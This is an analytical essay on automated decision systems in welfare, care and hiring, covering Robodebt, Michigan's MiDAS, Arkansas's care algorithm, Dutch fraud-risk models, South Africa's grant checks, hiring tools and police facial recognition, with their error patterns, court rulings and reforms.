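Normally, someone who claims that another person owes them money has to prove it. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) lists the reversal of this burden of proof among the reasons Robodebt was unlawful. An averaged income was no real evidence of what anyone had earned in a given fortnight, so many people had to answer a claim that the government had never supported.

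Recipients also had a harder time getting the evidence than the department would have. The department could legally require an employer to hand over pay records, while a former employee could only ask for them. Some employers had closed down or were unhelpful, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits. The department had told people on its website to keep their payslips for six months, but under the scheme it asked about earnings from up to five years earlier.

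Many people never replied; in the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients contacted the department. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking, and when someone did not reply, the system averaged their earnings anyway. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

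Answering could be just as risky. The first letter asked recipients to confirm their employer's name and their earnings for the period. People who recognised the yearly total confirmed it, and nobody warned them that the system would then spread it evenly over the period.

Recipients could still appeal, and officials relied heavily on this. An employee told the Royal Commission that discussions with the department's lawyers had ended in agreement that the risk of inaccurate debts already existed and that internal reviews and appeals dealt with it effectively. That was reasonable under the old process, when an officer had investigated before the department asked for money and an appeal was a second look at the evidence. Under Robodebt, an appeal might be the first time anyone looked at the facts, and it happened only if the person understood the debt well enough to challenge it. The debt notices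 did not explain how the system had calculated the amount.

### The assurance given to Cabinet

A second ministry, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for welfare law and policy. In November 2014 its policy staff advised that averaging did not comply with the legislation, which required a fortnightly assessment. In December its lawyers warned that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law.

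In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison agreed that they should develop the plan and work on the necessary legal changes. By 3 March they had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging. In it they wrote that no legislation was needed and that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income or calculated payments. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

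*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* says the assurance that nothing would change was false. The assurance was also useful, because an honest proposal would have required Parliament to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier. The Commission expected strong opposition to such a change.

The assurance was partly true, which may have made it easier to believe. The department had matched tax records for decades, and its officers had sometimes averaged income. A description that listed only these two steps would have fitted both the old process and the new one. The new process left out what officers used to do between finding a mismatch and resorting to an average.

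After newspapers reported wrong debts in December 2016, ministers continued to insist that the system had not changed. The head of the Department of Social Services wrote to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, that the way income was assessed had not changed. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law. The scheme continued until late 2019.

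### What has followed

Carney puts the final count at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share a further $475 million from a second class action, and that the government was due to pay it before the end of 2026.

The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter, which the government released in March 2026. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that they were Morrison, who later became prime minister, and five senior public servants. The NACC found that two of the public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena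 Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared Morrison and the other three. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because important admissions made during its investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial.

According to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, the government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. Two that bear directly on lost checks call for genuine consultation with frontline staff when an agency designs a new programme, and for better ways for those staff to report problems. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists both as implemented.

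Two larger reforms remain unfinished. One is a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with clear routes to review and published rules that outside experts can examine. The other is a body with the power to audit such systems. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that an independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced a bill to create the framework and oversight because the government had not done so. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* adds that the government has not restored the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, which would spare people from explaining very old earnings.

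Carney concludes that the reforms so far have restored adequate ways for individuals to challenge a decision, but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. Automated penalties remain part of the welfare system. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the government confirmed that some of the most severe penalties would resume, more than two years after it began suspending them over software errors and failures to follow social security policy.

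### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Robodebt provides no direct comparison between similar cases handled with and without staff, but Michigan comes closer to one. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraudulent unemployment claims.

A federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of MiDAS in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The system compared what claimants and employers had reported. It could spread a worker's earnings evenly over a three-month period, which produced false mismatches in the same way as Robodebt's averaging. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back and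 a penalty of up to four times their value.

Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a mismatch in payroll records cannot show. An official who calls the claimant can ask what happened and may learn that the employer made a mistake or that the claimant reported after-tax pay.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period and reported the results in 2017:

| | Software alone | Some staff involvement |
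|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share that were wrong | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number wrong | 34,200 | 9,900 |

An earlier review of 22,427 findings made by software alone had put the error rate at 93%, and many accounts of the case still cite that figure.

If staff involvement had reduced the error rate of the automated cases from 85% to 44%, about 16,000 fewer people would have faced a false finding of fraud. This estimate is rough because the agency did not assign cases at random, and staff may have received easier ones. Involving staff was also far from enough to prevent errors. They worked with the same faulty mismatches and reached the wrong answer in 44% of their cases.

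In 2022 Michigan's highest court ruled that people wrongly accused could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

An agency can also lose a check while keeping the staff who performed it. Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled and older people at home so that they do not have to move into nursing homes. Until January 2016, a state nurse visited each person, filled in a questionnaire and used professional judgement to decide how many hours of care the person needed. After that, nurses still asked the questions, but an algorithm used some of the answers to place each person in a group with a fixed number of hours, which the nurses could not change.

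Many people lost care although their condition had not improved. The journalist Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the algorithm cut the help given to Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Lecher also reported that a contractor had installed a version of the software that failed to account for diabetes. He described a second error, in how the software handled cerebral palsy, that produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom received too few hours.

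A nurse who knew a patient could not get out of bed alone would probably have questioned a sudden cut of 24 hours. Under the old process, she could have corrected it without knowing anything about the software. Under the new one, finding the errors took lawsuits in which lawyers questioned experts about how the algorithm worked.

The state had an argument for the change, since two nurses may give different hours to people with the same needs, while an algorithm applies the same formula to everyone. That consistency benefits people whose nurse would have been unusually strict, but it does not require a ban on exceptions. The state could have used the algorithm's answer as a starting point and asked nurses to explain any departure from it in writing.

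In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the algorithm on the people who had sued. In 2018 a lower-court judge struck down the rule adopting the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice and a chance to comment. The ruling did not decide whether the algorithm allocated care fairly, but public comment might have brought in the nurses and patients who knew what the old process included.

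Australia has since repeated the arrangement. Chaney told parliament in 2026 that, for most of a year, an automated tool had decided older people's level of home support, and that assessors could not override a result they believed to be wrong. According to The Medical Republic, the government made a change only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and the change covered only results that were "clearly incorrect".

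### Bad rules, bad faith or missing staff?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that automation was to blame, because averaging was a bad rule whoever applied it and two officials misled the people who might have stopped Robodebt. BTW Media argues that the scheme's decisive defect came before the software, which only made the defect repeatable.

The history of Robodebt supports much of this argument:

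| Version | Use of averaging | Who handled the case |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews before Robodebt | Last resort after enquiries | Compliance officers |
| Manual version, 2015 | Default if the recipient did not respond | Compliance officers |
| Online version, from 2016 | Default if the recipient did not respond | Software in most cases |

The 2015 version already used the harmful rule, when people still handled the cases. An officer who applied it to the woman in the averaging example without asking when she had worked would have reached the same false debt of $5,525. The rule therefore explains why the debts were wrong for people with uneven earnings, and why they were unlawful.

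The online system also made errors unrelated to averaging. It sometimes treated two versions of an employer's name as separate businesses and counted the wages twice. It also sometimes deleted income that a recipient had already declared. An officer reading the file would have had a good chance of noticing either mistake. Once staff were removed, nobody followed up an unanswered letter by trying another address or contacting the employer.

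The averaging rule was also connected to the staff cuts. The department had decided not to pay people to collect evidence, so it needed a rule that could produce an answer without it. Officials wanted to use averaging by default because they had hundreds of thousands of mismatches and too few officers to investigate them. Without averaging, an online system would have left every unanswered case open until an officer could look at it, and most of the expected savings would have disappeared.

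Bad faith helps explain how the scheme got through Cabinet and why it survived the Ombudsman's investigation, but honest officials could have made the same mistake about averaging. The software errors in Arkansas did not depend on anyone lying.

None of this makes automation harmful in itself. A department could have used the same software to find mismatches, written to the recipients, closed the cases they could explain and passed the rest to officers. That system would have raised fewer debts, and a larger share of them would have been real.

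Nobody can calculate how much of the damage came from each cause, because the department never measured it. It could have checked a sample of debts from the 2015 pilot against employers' pay records. Instead it launched the online version without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual version.

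## Systems that answer a different question

Robodebt's averaging rule correctly calculated people's average earnings when the task was to determine their actual earnings, and anyone who read the rule could see the switch. Such a switch is harder to notice in a machine-learned system because it happens when developers choose the target variable, the outcome the model learns to predict.

Officials who choose which benefit recipients to investigate want to know whether a person has broken a rule. No database records this for people nobody has investigated, so developers train a model on the files of past investigations. The model estimates how closely a person resembles those whom investigators caught. Similarly, an employer wants to know whether an applicant can do the job, but a model trained on past recruitment estimates how closely the applicant resembles the people recruiters chose.

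### From purpose to action

| Step | Benefit checks | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay people what the law entitles them to | Find someone who will do the job well |
| Target variable | An investigator recorded a breach | A recruiter offered an interview or a job |
| Training data | People investigated in the past | People who applied in the past |
| Score | Resemblance to those with a recorded breach | Resemblance to those whom recruiters chose |
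| Action | Investigate the highest scorers | Interview the highest scorers |

The purpose in the first row can stay the same even when every later row no longer matches it. An accuracy test will not reveal the mismatch, because it checks the scores only against the target variable. Social scientists routinely ask whether a test measures what its designers intended. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) adapts these checks into questions for developers to answer when deciding whether to build a model.

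### The case against predictive optimisation

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. They call this predictive optimisation. A college does this if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the best predictions. Admitting everyone above a set test score doesn't count, nor does using a model that copies the past decisions of admissions officers.

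They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight that were in use and had serious consequences for people. They raise seven objections:

- A good prediction may lead to a bad decision. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, and extra teaching will not keep her.
- The target variable differs from what the organisation wants to know. Courts care about future crimes, but their models predict arrests, which also depend on where the police patrol.
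- The training data come from different people or circumstances. One hospital model rated asthma patients as less likely to be readmitted, because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment.
- Many social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict. A formula using two facts about a defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that had access to 137.
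- Errors fall unequally on different groups, and changing the algorithm cannot fully correct this.
- A real opportunity to contest decisions takes staff time, which uses up the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can justify them, which reverses the usual practice of waiting for critics to prove harm. They chose the eight applications for their serious consequences, so we can't conclude that every other application has the same faults. But the first two objections are hard to avoid, since a developer has to choose a target variable and someone has to decide what to do about the score.

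### Officials predict too, only informally

A judge who refuses bail is guessing what the defendant would do if released, and a recruiter who rejects an applicant is guessing how well the applicant would have done the job. Neither usually writes the guess down or learns whether it was right. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that officials seldom test whether their written rules achieve anything.

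The informal methods a model replaces can be very poor. Dutch municipalities had access to a national fraud scorecard for about two decades. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, officials used it to score hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients even though its risk factors and their weights had no scientific backing.

Psychologists have also compared experts with formulas. A 2006 meta-analysis of 56 years of this research, cited in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), found that statistical methods were somewhat more accurate than clinicians.

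This is a strong reply to anyone who prefers officials because they think officials don't predict. It is weaker as a defence of a particular model, because studies of this kind judge the expert and the formula on the same outcome, so an agency cannot use them to check whether it chose the right outcome. An official may also change the question halfway through a case. If she finds that a claimant misread a form, she can stop looking for fraud and explain the form.

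Some economists argue that many decisions need only a prediction. In their example, to decide whether to carry an umbrella, you only need to know whether it will rain. Wang and colleagues answer that few public decisions are like this, because officials usually have several possible responses and the best one depends on why the outcome is likely.

A model does have one clear advantage over an official's hunch, which is that outsiders can take it apart. In Rotterdam they did.

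### Rotterdam's fraud-risk model

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank them by risk of fraud. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes to check whether the recipient lived alone.

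Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, persuaded the city to hand over the model and its source code. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in another file. The model used 315 inputs, among them age, sex, language skills, neighbourhood, relationship history and caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions about the person, into a score between 0 and 1.

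The model was trained on earlier investigations labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label covered accidental breaches as well as deliberate ones. An official might have asked whether someone was cheating, but the model could not distinguish a cheat from a person who had misunderstood a letter.

The city had picked some of the people in the training data at random, found others through anonymous tips, and found others through investigations aimed at particular groups, such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Mixing these methods can create false patterns. Suppose 10% of recipients in each of two districts have broken a rule. In the first, investigators check 500 people at random and find 50 breaches. In the second, they check 100 people, all named in tips, and find 40. A model trained on these 600 files would rate people in the second district as four times as risky,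 although the true rate of rule-breaking is the same in both.

To find out what raised a score, the journalists changed one characteristic for everybody in copies of the data. For example, they scored each person once as a man and once as a woman, and counted how many crossed the high-risk threshold each time. They also compared groups in the original data.

| Comparison | Relative chance of a high-risk score | Method |
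|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch against good Dutch | 2.2 times | Same people, language changed |
| Women against men | 1.25 times | Same people, sex changed |
| Long-term money problems against none | More than 2 times | Groups as found in the data |
| Migrant mother against single Dutch man | More than 5 times | Same people, several characteristics changed |

Age affected the model's scores more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880, so there was very little evidence about the people whose scores age affected most.

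These comparisons do not prove that the scores were wrong. The journalists never received the fraud labels, so they could not check whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often.

The city's own evaluation, which is more informative about accuracy, found the model 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks had found breaches by about 21% of recipients. If the 50% refers to the share of investigations that find a breach, then 1,000 investigations guided by the model would find about 315, compared with 210 at random. That is a real gain, but about 685 of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the model's performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing".

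Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted to find changes in people's circumstances quickly and adjust their benefits before they received too much or too little. That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't by itself justify investigating the people with the highest scores. If someone is likely to break the rules because she reads Dutch badly, an interpreter might prevent the mistake. The model gave officials a ranked list without reasons, so investigating the people on it was the obvious response.

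The city changed the model's inputs four times but could not remove the bias, so it suspended the model in 2021. According to an article by WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors had criticised the city because recipients could not find out whether the model had flagged them.

### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court had already ruled on a more secretive system. System Risk Indication (SyRI) let public bodies combine their records and produce a list of people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens* reports that the responsible ministry refused to publish the risk indicators, arguing that lawbreakers would then know which data to concentrate on.

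Several civil society groups and two individuals sued. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But they held that a government that does so has a special responsibility to balance this use properly against privacy.

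The court held that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, because officials could keep it for up to two years and use it in deciding whom to investigate. The state had argued that a report was only a reason to look further and had no legal consequences of its own. The law allowed officials to draw on 17 broad categories of data and did not require anyone to tell people that they were the subject of a report.

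Secrecy was the decisive problem. The government disclosed neither the risk indicators nor how the system combined them, so the court could not verify how SyRI worked, and people on the list could not dispute why they were there. The judges also saw a danger of unintended bias, because officials had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods they regarded as problem areas. They concluded that the law had too few safeguards to strike a fair balance. The government did not appeal.

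The court's reasoning about SyRI applies directly to target variables. If the indicators are secret, neither a judge nor the person on the list can tell whether the system detects fraud or something that tends to accompany it, such as poverty. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated, and it did not forbid risk scores.

### Bank deposits in place of need

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with little or no income. The grant was digital from the start, so software did not replace officials, but it shows how a measurable proxy can take the place of what a law is meant to address, even without machine learning.

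Under the law, eligibility depends on need, but the system checks bank accounts and government databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that the check could treat any deposit as income, including a temporary loan or money received on another person's behalf. GroundUp's *SRD grant increase is “simply unaffordable” says Treasury* adds that the check has often excluded people whose friends or relatives occasionally sent them money. Such help is often a sign of need, but the check could count it as evidence that the person isn't poor.

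Regulations in April 2022 made applications online-only and treated many automated results as final. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, when the government estimated the target group at 18.3 million. The regulations also changed the income test, so the fall does not show how many eligible people were refused because of the checks.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. On 23 January 2025 the High Court of South Africa (2025) ruled for them and declared several regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks.

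The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to allAfrica, the claimants said that a third of the database checks wrongly excluded people and that 99% of appeals by applicants failed. By itself, the 99% figure could mean that nearly all the refusals were correct, or that the appeals relied on the same bad data.

The two sides also disagree about the grant's purpose. The Treasury argues that the High Court mistook a limited relief payment for a general grant against poverty. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports the government's warning that complying with the ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year. The appeal judges asked whether the online system unfairly excludes people without phones or internet access, and reserved their decision.

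### Personality from a video or a CV

Interviewers have long judged personality from how people talk and behave. Several companies now sell software that assesses it from a recorded interview, a CV or a social media profile. Such software is useful only if it measures a personality trait and that trait predicts performance in the job.

Some systems that score personality fail a basic requirement because they give the same person different results. In 2021, reporters from the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested a product that scores personality from video. The scores changed when an actress put on glasses or a headscarf, and when the reporters added a bookshelf to the background. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) audited two products that infer personality from CVs and online profiles. One of them often gave the same CV different scores as a PDF and as plain text.

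The evidence is better for large collections of online behaviour. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) predicted people's answers to a personality questionnaire from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the actual answers, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Predictions by the same people's friends averaged 0.49.

Even a well-measured personality trait predicts job performance only weakly. In a 2022 review of selection methods, Sackett and colleagues estimated an average correlation of 0.19 between performance and conscientiousness, the trait usually thought most useful to employers. If an inferred score correlates at 0.56 with the trait and has no other connection with performance, its correlation with performance is 0.56 × 0.19, or about 0.11, which would account for roughly 1% of the variation in workers' performance.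 For structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same job-related questions, the review's estimate was 0.42.

Other products predict success directly instead of assessing personality. HireVue, which sells software for assessing recorded interviews, uses a different measure of success for each job, such as sales for a sales representative or staying a year for a flight attendant. Wang and colleagues report that HireVue's models had AUCs between 0.68 and 0.81. AUC, a common measure, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful person above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But HireVue trains its models on people the employer has already hired, and these figures may not hold for applicants, who vary much more. In 2021 the company announced that it had stopped analysing faces, which it said added little to its predictions.

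An employer that uses a general-purpose language model may never choose a target variable. A recruiter asks the model to rate an applicant, and the model may weigh signals such as the prestige of former employers in ways nobody specified. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) adapts a method that labour economists use on human recruiters, varying the details of a candidate's profile and measuring how much each one changes the model's rating. An employer could use the same method to learn which question the model is in effect answering.

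### The lawsuit against Eightfold

Eightfold is a Californian company whose software ranks job applicants for large employers. In January 2026 two experienced applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, filed a class action, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*. They allege that Eightfold gathers information from outside people's applications, including social media profiles and location data, and scores each applicant from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". They say employers typically look only at the high scorers. They also cite a privacy policy that allows Eightfold to infer a person's attitudes, intelligence and predispositions.

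The applicants argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, like a company that sells background checks. If it is, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 would entitle applicants to know about a report and to correct it before an employer rejects them. This argument does not require them to prove that the scores are biased or wrong. The National Law Review puts the possible damages at $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation.

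Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers supplied. The case moved to federal court, where the company asked the judge to dismiss it. In its final brief, the company argued that it makes software for employers and does not compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports (summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, described the case as still undecided on 1 October.

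Eightfold's own researchers tested the company's Match Score on about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025). They counted a candidate as successful if the employer had, for example, invited the person to an on-site interview, made an offer or hired them. Match Score reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the best general-purpose language model tested. Its selection rates were also nearly equal across races, while the language models' rates were not.

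These results show that the tool predicts recruiters' decisions well, but they don't measure how anyone performed at work. A candidate whom recruiters wrongly rejected counts as a failure. If recruiters saw the scores before choosing whom to interview, the scores would also have caused some of the agreement. An employer could reasonably use such a tool to apply its existing preferences more consistently, but it would need evidence about job performance to claim that the tool finds better workers.

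### Information that nobody collected

An inference can put information, true or false, on file about someone who never disclosed it. Suppose 10,000 volunteers answer a personality questionnaire and share their browsing history, and a developer trains a model to predict the answers from the history. An employer then applies the model to an applicant who has shared only her browsing history. The model uses patterns learned from the volunteers to give her a score for anxiety.

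This makes the usual protections less effective. The applicant may have agreed to share her browsing history without knowing what it could reveal. If the score is wrong, correcting her data will not help, because the history is accurate and the mistake is in how the system derived the score from it.

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European data protection law concentrates on the data people provide and gives them little control over what organisations infer from the data. They propose a new right covering inferences that threaten privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and are used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and statistically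 reliable. People could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

The second requirement would reveal that the question had changed. Rotterdam would have had to explain why resembling people with a recorded breach justified a home visit. A hiring model can repeat the same inference for every employer that buys it, so there is more reason to demand an explanation for it than for a human interviewer's hunch, which affects one vacancy. Critics can still fairly object that nobody demands such an explanation from the interviewer, and that companies might answer with boilerplate.

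The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the existing law on 1 August 2022, when it held in Case C-184/20 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait fall under the stricter rules for sensitive data. Organisations may process such data only under specific exceptions. The case concerned a Lithuanian rule that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, including the name of his spouse or partner. An ethics commission would publish some of this information online. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce the man's sexual orientation from his partner's name.

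Read broadly, the ruling covers much ordinary information, because a surname can suggest ethnic origin and a shopping list can suggest an illness. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has reached a related conclusion under equality law. Lighthouse Reports quotes it as saying that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination based on origin.

The stricter rules cover only the traits on the EU's list, such as health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. The list does not include being a poor "team player" or having a low likelihood of success. An applicant who loses a job because of such a label would gain more from Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal than from the court's ruling.

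## How the pattern of errors changes

Two processes with the same error rate can carry different risks. One may concentrate its errors on a particular group, misjudge the same person every time, or make the same mistake about that person wherever they apply. Organisations usually compare a new system with their staff by asking which makes fewer mistakes, and that comparison doesn't reveal these patterns.

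Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to a benefit that they must renew every year for five years, and 10% of the renewals are wrongly refused, or 500 in total. If clerks make these mistakes at random, about 410 people lose the benefit at least once, most of them for a single year, and almost certainly nobody loses it in all five. If a program wrongly refuses the same 100 people every year, those people go without the benefit for all five years, while the other 900 never lose it.

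The program harms fewer people, and an agency could reasonably prefer it if a refusal were only a nuisance. But when households need the benefit to pay rent, it is probably worse for one household to lose it for five years than for five households to lose it for one year each. Applying again is also a good remedy for a clerk's carelessness, but it doesn't help with a fixed rule, because the same form will get the same result.

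### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to find out which people a system's errors would harm. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a machine-learned model meant to replace caseworkers in deciding which new welfare applications to send to investigators. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and be right about a larger share of them.

Three news organisations, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, examined the model together. The city gave them its code and ran their tests on its own records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

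| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The model's 15 inputs did not include nationality, but other facts about a person can stand in for it. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures. Precision, however, was lower for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

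The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It could not have equalised every measure, because when base rates differ, an imperfect model that treats groups equally by some measures must treat them unequally by others. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the others really needed investigating. Suppose a model caught 70% of such people in both groups, and two-thirds of its flags were correct in both. Among 100 Dutch applicants, it would rightly flag 33 and wrongly flag about 16 of the other 53, a false positive rate of 31%. Among 100 non-Dutch applicants, it would rightly flag 42 and wrongly flag 21 of the other 40, a rate of 53%. The base rates came from investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were open to interpretation.

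Amsterdam also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they replace people. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, republished by the Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag foreigners and men. Replacing the caseworkers would therefore have shifted wrongful flags from one set of people to another, which a comparison of overall accuracy would not have revealed.

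The data scientists tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among applicants whose files had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the rest. They did the opposite among applicants whose files had been in order. The gap between nationalities nearly disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that fixing one group's errors would not guarantee fairness to others, such as migrant women.

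From June to August 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at picking the right ones. The direction of its errors had also changed: Dutch nationals were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The corrected model was therefore biased in the same direction as the caseworkers it was meant to improve on.

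Published accounts disagree about how the city compared the model with caseworkers. MIT Technology Review describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could compare it only with their earlier figures. The model probably flagged too many applications because its threshold was too low. More than half of the files used to train it had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged roughly 7% of people. Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed. Chance may account for part of it, since 1,600 applications yield only a modest number of wrong flags in each group.

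The city stopped the project in November 2023 and went back to caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a decision to go back to the analog process", with biases of its own. He has a point, but the model flagged more people without being more accurate, so the city had little reason to continue. A promised report on caseworkers' biases has been postponed several times.

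### The British benefits models

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions also uses a machine-learned model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the department's February 2024 fairness analysis through a freedom of information request. The analysis found statistically significant disparities in outcomes by age, disability, relationship status and nationality, the Guardian reported that December. The department had not tested for disparities by race, sex or religion.

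The department saw no immediate concern about unfair treatment, because a member of staff makes the final decision on each request. Staff review may prevent a wrongful refusal, but people who are wrongly flagged still face questions and a wait, and they request advances because they need money quickly. Statistical significance does not show how large a gap is, because with enough claims even a tiny gap can be statistically significant.

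In 2026 the department ran a live test of another model, which picks Universal Credit claims for review. The most useful result would be the share of reviewed claims in each group that turned out to be correct, compared with the same share for claims picked by staff and claims picked at random. The random sample matters most because it avoids the mix of tips and targeted checks in Rotterdam's data.

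### Searching police photographs

British police also use facial recognition after a crime to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites an official count of 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026.

The Home Office commissioned a test of the software from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The laboratory assembled about 180,000 police photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women, and searched them for 401 volunteers. In some searches the volunteer's own photograph was in the database, and in others it was not, so that any match above the chosen similarity score had to be wrong. National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports how often that happened. At a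 threshold of 0.8, the results amount to the following for every 1,000 searches:

| Person in the picture | Searches that return a wrong person |
|---|---|
| Black women | 99 |
| Asian men | 53 |
| Asian women | 30 |
| Black men | 4 |
| White women | 1 |
| White men | 0 |
| Everyone | 27 |

A force that saw only the last row would have little idea of the risk shown in the first. The figure for Black women is based on 60 volunteers and could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 150, but even the low end is far above the figure for white women.

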